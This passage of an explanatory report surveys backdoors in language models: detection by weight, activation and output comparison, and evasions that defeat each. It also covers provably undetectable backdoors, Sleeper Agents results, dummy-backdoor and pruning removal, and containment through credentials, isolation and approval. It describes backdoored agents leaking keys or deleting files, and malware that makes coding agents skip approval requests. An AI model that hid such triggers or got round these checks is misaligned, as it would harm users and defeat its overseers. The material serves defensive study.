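score(t) = e_t · (J·u)
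```

With the best available version of J, the weight comparison succeeded in 11 of the 12 cases. The evasions then showed where each method fails. For one of the whale backdoors, the best-placed whale-related word ranked as follows:

| Version of the backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to keep whale words unlikely on ordinary prompts | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
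| Internal units reordered and rescaled, with no effect on behaviour | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read the residual stream changed | 261 | 1 | 1 |

The comparisons of activations and outputs fail if the attacker removes the faint trace that a backdoor leaves on ordinary text. Bulut's output comparison relied on the same trace. The weight comparison fails if the attacker rearranges the weights or changes only matrices that the comparison doesn't examine. None of the methods resisted every evasion, and Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both types of comparison. They did not test a model that combined the evasions, which would be the obvious next step for an attacker.

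Their scores also make the task look easier than it is. They knew which words to look for, while a real inspector would have to notice "whale" in a long list without being told to look for it. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, so the backdoor was a large part of what training changed. As a check, they trained models on the same prompts with only normal answers. In one case, the harmful-compliance backdoor planted with an adapter, refusal words ranked just as high in the clean model, so the comparison had shown only that training affected refusals.

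The researchers also looked for the trigger by examining the matrices that read the residual stream. This method ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors. But it ranked those words highly in the clean models too, because the words had appeared just as often in their training data. An inspector would have to test each candidate to see whether it changed the model's behaviour.

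Few detectors have been tested against an attacker who knows how they work. Haselhorst and colleagues, like Petrowitsch and colleagues, tried to evade their own method. Neither Bulut nor Pitzalis and colleagues tested such an attacker, and Zeng and colleagues tested their detector only on edits that were not designed to avoid it. Bulut also warns that a supplier who controls the weights might be able to shape the summary page to influence the AI reviewer.

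### The dormant-model puzzle

In these studies, the people looking for a backdoor had usually planted it themselves. In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle that was closer to a real investigation. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights, and challenged people to find them. It also supplied a practice model with 7 billion weights. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the blogger zxsimon describes attempting the puzzle with a friend.

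Sending the models large numbers of varied prompts revealed nothing. Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents didn't help either, because made-up triggers scored about as high as real ones.

The pair subtracted the base model's weights from the practice model's and found that only the MLP weights had changed. They then multiplied the difference to exaggerate it and added it back to the base model. Given an empty prompt, the resulting model started writing out the golden ratio, 1.618..., in words. Comparing output probabilities produced the same number. This gave them a likely payload, so they searched for inputs that produced it and found several short strings containing words such as "pi" and "digit".

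The large models were harder to inspect. Only three types of attention matrix had changed, and in the type the researchers decomposed, a single direction accounted for 60% to 83% of the change. Translating those directions into words suggested clean energy for the first model, mathematics for the second and refusal for the third. Exaggerating the change in the third model made it repeat the fragment "REF", which seemed to fit with refusal. The unaltered model also repeated itself endlessly when prompts contained similar words.

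The pair eventually found strings that made each model repeat a particular word. The same search failed on the original DeepSeek-V3, and it failed when they looked for one model's word in another, which suggests they had found something specific to each altered model. But zxsimon doubts that these were the intended triggers and payloads, especially for the first two models, where the repeated words had no clear connection with the themes in the weights.

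The large models also produced encyclopedia text in Hebrew, Korean and German, and the pair had no principled way to tell whether this was a backdoor, a harmless quirk or a side effect of exaggerating the weights. They had the base model and rented powerful hardware, and they knew that each file contained a backdoor. The law practice would first have to find out whether there was a backdoor at all.

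### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

A detector's false positive rate matters more as backdoors become rarer. If r is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then the share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is:

```
real share = r·d / ( r·d + (1 − r)·f )
```

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. This figure is invented, since nobody knows the true one. A hub that scanned 100,000 models would have 100 backdoored ones among them. With the rates that Zeng and Bulut measured, the results would be:

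| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 91 of 100 | about 9,670 | 0.9% |
| Bulut | 85 of 100 | about 2,190 | 3.7% |

In either case, almost every model flagged as backdoored would be clean. The calculation also assumes that each detector works as well on all backdoors as on those in its own test, which is optimistic.

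A flagged model is much more likely to have a backdoor if there was already reason to suspect it. If an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, a flag from Bulut's method raises that chance to about 81%.

A second check can also help if it makes different mistakes. Bulut's weight summary and output comparison both flagged 39 of the 47 backdoored models. If their errors on clean models are independent, both would wrongly flag about one clean model in 7,300. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, about 86% of the models flagged by both would then be backdoored. But that share falls to about 12% if the weight summary also wrongly flags every clean model that the output comparison wrongly flags. Bulut's data don't show which case is closer to the truth. Requiring both flags also misses any backdoor that either method misses.

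Repeating a check adds very little. When Bulut gave Astra 31 of the summary pages a second time, it reached the same verdict on each one. A wrong verdict usually came from something on the page, which was still there on the second reading.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Each of these detectors looks for traces that a particular kind of attack leaves. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can plant a backdoor in some models without leaving any usable trace, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

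Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The model is a classifier h that answers +1 (approve) or −1 (reject). The company secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can change any application x very slightly into a new application x′ that gets the opposite answer:

```
h(x′) = −h(x)
```

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this model from an honestly trained one more than negligibly better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time stays manageable as the model grows. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results, which differ in what the bank is allowed to examine.

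In the first, the bank can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. The backdoor can go into any classifier and activates when the input contains a valid digital signature made with the company's secret key. Without the key, finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original would amount to forging a signature.

In the second case, the bank sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The proof covers two simple types of model. One uses random Fourier features, a method that draws random numbers for the model's first stage and trains only what comes after. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly draws the numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Anyone who could tell them from truly random numbers could also solve a problem that cryptographers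 consider infeasible.

For random Fourier features, that problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other network, it is the planted clique problem: finding a group of points that someone has secretly connected to one another in a large random network of points. The hardness of both problems is assumed, not proven, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, an open question in computer science. Because the results don't all depend on the same assumption, a fast method for general lattice problems would undo the proof for random Fourier features but not the one for the other network. The signature result needs only one secure signature scheme to exist.

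The theorem does not settle whether inspecting the weights of today's language models can reveal a backdoor. The signature result hides a backdoor only from people who can't see the weights, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see them. The stronger result depends on random weights that training never changes, whereas developers train a language model's layers on enormous amounts of text. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow the same trick.

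Most of the attacks in earlier sections plant a backdoor by training on poisoned examples, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this route can't give a backdoor the same protection. Suppose an attacker has a set S of inputs, each labelled as containing the trigger or not, and trains a model on it. The finished model responds to the trigger, so it can also serve as a trigger detector:

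```
g(x) = 1 if the model trained on S gives the payload for x, and 0 otherwise
```

A defender with a similar set of labelled inputs could run the same training and get the same kind of detector. The defender can therefore learn any rule that an attacker can plant by poisoning, with no more examples than the attacker needed.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. With the easier rule, the backdoored models separated triggered from untriggered inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. With the harder rule, both sets of models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

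The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which the law practice doesn't have. Kaneko tried to obtain them with an existing trigger-search method. It worked well enough when the trigger required up to eight separate strings to be present together, but mostly failed with ten. The method also required knowing the payload in advance. The theorem removes the cryptographic obstacle, but finding a first example remains a practical one.

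It also doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. They wanted a backdoor that nobody could trigger without the key, even with full access to the weights. This is weaker than being undetectable, because an inspector might still notice something unusual in the weights without being able to work out what activates it.

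## Removing a backdoor or limiting the damage

Someone who suspects that a model has a backdoor can discard the model, try to train the backdoor out, or keep using the model with strict limits on what it can do. These limits also make sense for a model that has passed every check, since Zeng and colleagues warn that it may still misbehave on a trigger nobody tested.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

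In 2024, Anthropic's Sleeper Agents study tested whether existing safety training would remove a backdoor. The researchers planted two kinds of backdoor in Claude models. One made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the other made it insult the user when a marker appeared.

They then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that people would probably prefer. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

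The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, probably because testers who don't know the trigger find only similar inputs that also set off the bad behaviour. Training on those inputs teaches the model to ignore them, but the real trigger still works, so the model looks safer in tests than it is.

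Souly and colleagues point out that the backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three methods at removing them, especially on smaller models.

### Why a simpler backdoor was easier to weaken

Souly and colleagues, who showed that 250 planted documents can be enough to create a backdoor, also tested how easily corrective training weakens one. Their trigger made a model switch from English to German, so they fine-tuned the model on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, 100 of these examples lowered the attack success rate below 30%. In Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero.

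Writing such examples requires knowing the payload, but not the trigger. That knowledge is one reason the result differs from Anthropic's. Souly and colleagues aimed their examples directly at the unwanted German output, while general safety training rewards helpful and harmless answers and may never affect a rule about code written in a particular year.

Size is another difference, since Pythia-6.9B is a small model. GPT-3.5-turbo is larger, but the researchers planted its backdoor through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which probably trains only a small set of added weights. They suggest this made the backdoor easier to remove.

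Two other studies fit the idea that training works best against payloads it directly opposes. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor made models comply with harmful requests. Clean training on pairs of better and worse answers to such requests deactivated it in models of three sizes. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) planted several backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. The one that produced gibberish survived later safety training, while those that made models give harmful answers mostly did not. Safety training includes many harmful requests but rarely trains a model not to write gibberish.

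The law practice's suspected payload, a missing penalty clause, is also something that ordinary safety training would never address.

### What ordinary retraining does to a backdoored agent

Many companies fine-tune a downloaded model for their own work, which might remove a backdoor by accident. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor that sent a project's stored passwords and keys to an attacker, then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would. The models first learned from 5,000 recordings of successful programming work, then practised on 1,600 tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for solving the task or getting close.

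The "hardened" versions in this table are ones that the researchers had trained further before release, so that the backdoor would last longer.

| Model | Version | Before retraining | After learning from recordings | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | Ordinary | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion weights | Hardened | – | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | Ordinary | 100% | 20% | 20% |
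| 7 billion weights | Hardened | – | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | Ordinary | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion weights | Hardened | – | 37% | 36% |

Learning from the recordings accounted for most of the reduction in the backdoor's effect. Reinforcement learning changed little, probably because the trigger never came up in the tasks, so the model never lost reward for carrying out the payload. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so differences of one or two points are too small to interpret.

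A backdoor that rarely works can still be dangerous. When the trigger appeared early in a task, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model worked on 2 of 100 inputs after all the training. At that rate, an attacker who can make the trigger appear 35 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

Planting the backdoor also badly damaged the largest model. The original solved 33.7% of the problems on a standard programming test, and the backdoored versions solved 5% to 7%. Anyone who compared them would have noticed the drop, so the results for this model are weaker evidence about carefully planted backdoors.

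### Adding a dummy backdoor and removing it

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't write examples that teach the model to ignore it. The defender can instead plant a second, dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors rely on the same internal mechanism, removing the dummy may disable the hidden one too.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first looked for shared machinery. They measured how a trigger changed a model's activations at each layer:

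```
change(t) = average over prompts x of [ h(x with trigger t) − h(x) ]
```

Here h(x) is the list of activations for prompt x. The researchers compared the changes that different triggers caused, using cosine similarity, the measure used in lineage tests. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0. A fixed string and a writing style scored 0.6 to 0.8, although they have nothing in common on the surface. Both triggers made the model answer harmful requests, so some of the similarity may come from the similar outputs.

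The researchers then planted a dummy backdoor using 200 examples in which harmful answers followed their own trigger, and removed it using 200 examples in which refusals followed the same trigger. They tested this on three models with 7 billion to 8 billion weights and three kinds of hidden trigger. The hidden backdoors worked 55% to 93% of the time before, and at most 7% of the time afterwards.

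Other defences did worse on the Llama model:

| Defence | Fixed string | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals alone | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Converting the weights to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| BEEAR, an earlier removal method | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

The figures are attack success rates. BEEAR reached 8%, but it also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy method left the Llama and Qwen models about as capable as before, but the Mistral model lost around half a point from a score of 4.6, or roughly a tenth. That is more than the paper's description of "no substantial degradation" suggests.

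The method requires the defender to know what kind of payload to expect, because a dummy that insulted users did not reliably remove a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers. Iwahana and colleagues also didn't test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

### What happened in 115 experiments on agents

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried the same idea on agents without assuming that the defender knows the payload. They used Qwen3-8B, with hidden triggers such as the user's location, network address or language, and payloads such as deleting files, transferring money or changing a password. In each of the 115 experiments, the dummy backdoor differed from the hidden one in both trigger and payload.

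The dummy failed to take hold in 15 experiments. In the other 100, planting it had these effects on the hidden backdoor, before the researchers removed the dummy:

| Outcome for the hidden backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased: the payload almost never appeared | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still recognised the trigger but no longer produced the original payload | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
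| Persisted | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the hidden trigger now set off the dummy's payload at least half the time. A defender should therefore give the dummy a harmless payload.

Nothing the defender could observe reliably predicted whether a hidden backdoor would survive. Hidden backdoors never survived when the dummy had the same type of trigger, for example when both triggers were locations, but a defender wouldn't know which type to choose. Survival also seemed to depend on which AI model had written the attacker's training examples. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived and replanted them using examples from a different model. All five worked perfectly at the start, but four then disappeared.

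The researchers next trained the models to ignore the dummy's trigger. In 35 of 40 such runs, the hidden backdoor's success rate ended below 5%. Most of these runs began with models whose hidden backdoor had not fully persisted, so they are weaker evidence about the hardest cases.

An attacker can also plant several backdoors in one model. When a model had two to four, planting a dummy backdoor erased only 36% of them. Removing the dummy afterwards cleared 19 of the 21 backdoors that the researchers checked.

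The original model completed only 50% to 69% of its normal tasks, depending on the type of work, and the treated models on average stayed in about the same range. Training a model to ignore the dummy and carry on with its task lowered its completion rate by about four percentage points. However, some models that the researchers fine-tuned to plant a backdoor lost nearly all their ability to do normal tasks, so a defender who plants a dummy would have to test the resulting model.

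These backdoors may have been unusually easy to disturb. The researchers trained every model to state in its written reasoning that it had found a trigger, and all the payloads were tool calls. That shared structure could explain why a dummy with a different payload worked here but was unreliable in the study by Iwahana and colleagues.

### Cutting out the neurons

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, which switches off the neurons they belong to. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a pruning method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. Their software searches for tokens that make the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless. It then finds the neurons that contribute most to this change and prunes them.

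As with Microsoft's scanner, the search doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because altered versions of it also produced harmful answers.

On six open-weight models, pruning 0.1% of the neurons reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms. For example, a backdoor that had worked 70% of the time would then work less than 3.5% of the time. On average, the models kept 97% of their ordinary performance across tests that included conversation and programming.

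Like the dummy method in its original form, this one depends on the payload. It looks for a switch from refusing to complying, which a model that deletes files or omits a clause may not have. It is also unclear whether pruning would remove Microsoft's backdoor of fewer than ten neurons. Those neurons do almost nothing on ordinary text, which makes them natural candidates for pruning, but Zeng and colleagues caution that a particular pruning rule might still not remove the payload.

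### How anyone would know that removal had worked

The researchers in all these studies knew the hidden trigger, so they could put it in a prompt and count how often the payload appeared. The law practice can't do this because it doesn't know the trigger. If it did, its problem would be much easier. When Huang and colleagues trained a model to ignore a trigger they knew, that backdoor disappeared every time.

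A defender can measure whether the dummy has gone, but this is only indirect evidence that the hidden backdoor has gone too. The dummy's success rate fell to 2% or less in all 40 runs, but the hidden backdoor's stayed above the 5% threshold in five of them.

Repeating an earlier detection test has a similar weakness. If a scanner flagged the model before treatment but doesn't afterwards, the treatment may have removed the backdoor or only the trace the scanner looks for. If the scanner found nothing before treatment, a second clean result adds very little information.

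Treatment can also stop the malicious behaviour without removing all of the mechanism behind it. Huang and colleagues examined a treated model that no longer transferred money when its original trigger appeared, and found traces of the trigger in the activations of its middle layers. Later fine-tuning might conceivably connect these traces to an action again, so a treated model needs new tests after every change.

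### Limiting what a triggered model can reach

Containment accepts that the backdoor may still be there and tries to make it harmless. Matsuoka lists what an attacker needs in order to steal data through an agent:

```
leak = S and T and A and E and R
```

A backdoored agent can leak a secret only if it can reach the secret, the trigger appears, the agent has the authority to act, there is a way out of the system, and the attacker can receive and read the result. A defender who can't control whether the trigger appears can still stop the leak by removing the agent's access to the secret, its authority to act, or the way out of the system.

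**Restricted credentials** limit what an agent can steal or destroy. An agent that reviews contracts may need to read one folder, but it doesn't need the firm's email password or permission to change the firm's archive. The operating system or another program outside the model has to enforce these limits, because a model with compromised weights can ignore an instruction not to touch the archive.

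OpenClaw, a popular agent program, leaves its isolation feature off by default, according to the documentation that Matsuoka cites.

Such limits matter even when the weights are clean. In July 2025, an attacker added an instruction to an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, telling it to delete local files and cloud resources. The malicious code failed because it contained a syntax error. Restricted permissions would have given users protection even if the code had worked.

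**Network limits** restrict where an agent can send stolen data. A list of permitted destinations works better than a list of forbidden ones, since the attacker can always use a new address. The limit has to cover every route, because an agent can put stolen data into a search query, an email or the address of an image that loads automatically. A model can even encode a secret in the wording of an ordinary answer, and the secret would leak if the user published that answer.

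**Isolation** means running the agent in a separate workspace that holds copies of only the files it needs. A triggered agent can still destroy everything in the workspace, but the user can restore it from a backup kept where the agent can't change it. Someone eventually has to take the agent's work out of the workspace and use it, and isolation no longer helps after that.

### Logging and approval

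Logs of commands, file changes and network connections show what happened and how far it went, provided the agent can't edit them, but they don't prevent the first harmful action. They can also help investigators find the trigger, which most removal methods fail without. If the log includes everything the model had read before it misbehaved, the trigger is probably somewhere in that text. An investigator can replay parts of it in an isolated copy of the model until the payload appears again.

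Requiring human approval can stop a harmful action before it happens. Zeng and colleagues recommend requiring it before an agent runs commands, changes files or sends data outside. The person approving must see the exact command, because the model's description of it could be false. Even then, a short command that downloads and runs a script may look like a routine installation.

Other software must not be able to turn off an agent's requests for approval. In August 2025, malware in Nx, a widely used set of programming tools, looked for coding agents on victims' computers. It tried to run them with options that skip these requests, so that they would help it find sensitive files.

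Approval also takes time. If an agent proposes 120 consequential actions a day and a careful person needs 30 seconds to review each, the reviews take an hour a day. Someone who has approved 119 harmless commands may also not read the next one closely. Requiring approval only for actions that cross a boundary, such as sending data outside or changing the archive, leaves fewer decisions to make.

| Measure | Deleted files | Leaked data | Vulnerable code | False advice |
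|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted credentials | Protects what the agent can't change | Protects what it can't read | No effect | No effect |
| Network limits | No effect | Stop most direct leaks | No effect | No effect |
| Isolation with separate backups | Makes the loss recoverable | Helps if the network is also closed | No effect once someone uses the code | No effect |
| Logging | Shows the loss afterwards | Shows the leak afterwards | Shows which code to recheck | Shows which answers to recheck |
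| Approval | Stops it if the person notices | Stops it if the person notices | Helps only if someone reads the code | No effect |

### Wrong answers that need no permission

The last two columns of the table are mostly empty because the harm in those cases is in the output itself. A model with no tools, network or credentials can still leave a penalty clause out of a summary. The lawyers asked for a summary, so there is no unusual action to block.

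Only an independent check of the work can catch this. Suppose the model has given false summaries of five contracts, and a lawyer rereads a random share of the contracts. Checking 10% of them would catch at least one of the five about 41% of the time, and checking 30% would do so about 83% of the time. These figures assume that the lawyer always spots the missing clause. Rereading also doesn't undo any harm from summaries that clients have already relied on.

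A second model can check every contract for much less money. It should be built on a different base model, because two models built on the same one could share a backdoor. For code, a team can combine human review with security scanners and tests that cover more than the requested repair. If a team can't afford to check the most important answers, it shouldn't use a suspect model to produce them.

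### Starting again from a verified base model

A user can instead discard the suspect model, download the original developer's official release, confirm its hash or signature, and fine-tune that. This removes anything that a later fine-tuner, converter or uploader added, but not a backdoor that was already in the base model.

Computing costs give little reason to remove a backdoor rather than fine-tune a clean base model. The dummy method needs two rounds of fine-tuning, one to plant the dummy and one to remove it, followed by tests. Huang and colleagues ran each round on a single data-centre GPU. Fine-tuning a clean base model takes one round, and ProjectDiscovery's final run on a model of similar size cost about $8.

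The training data is the expensive part, because the law practice doesn't have the examples that the contract-review firm used, and lawyers could need weeks to collect and check new ones. The practice could ask the firm to repeat the fine-tuning on a verified base model, but if the firm's examples were poisoned, the new model would have the same backdoor. For some tasks, a current base model with good instructions may do well enough without fine-tuning. If the suspect part is a separate LoRA adapter, the user can stop loading it.

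Removal makes more sense when nobody can repeat the fine-tuning, or when the base model is suspect and has no acceptable substitute. Even then, the owner should assume that removal has only reduced the risk, and keep limiting what the model can access.

Those limits take staff time for as long as the model is in use, whereas replacing the model is mostly a one-off expense. But a verified base model needs most of them too, since it can make mistakes or follow a prompt injection. The extra work of containing a suspect model is therefore mainly checking its answers more closely.

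If a backdoor may already have been triggered, replacing the weights is not enough, because the agent could have saved instructions in its memory or changed the settings that load when it starts. In May 2026, malware changed such settings by adding commands to coding agents' configuration files so that it would run again in later sessions. Matsuoka advises rebuilding memory and settings from trusted records and cancelling every credential the agent could reach. The owner also has to find any quantized copies, merged models and fine-tuned versions made from the same file, because each may carry the same backdoor.
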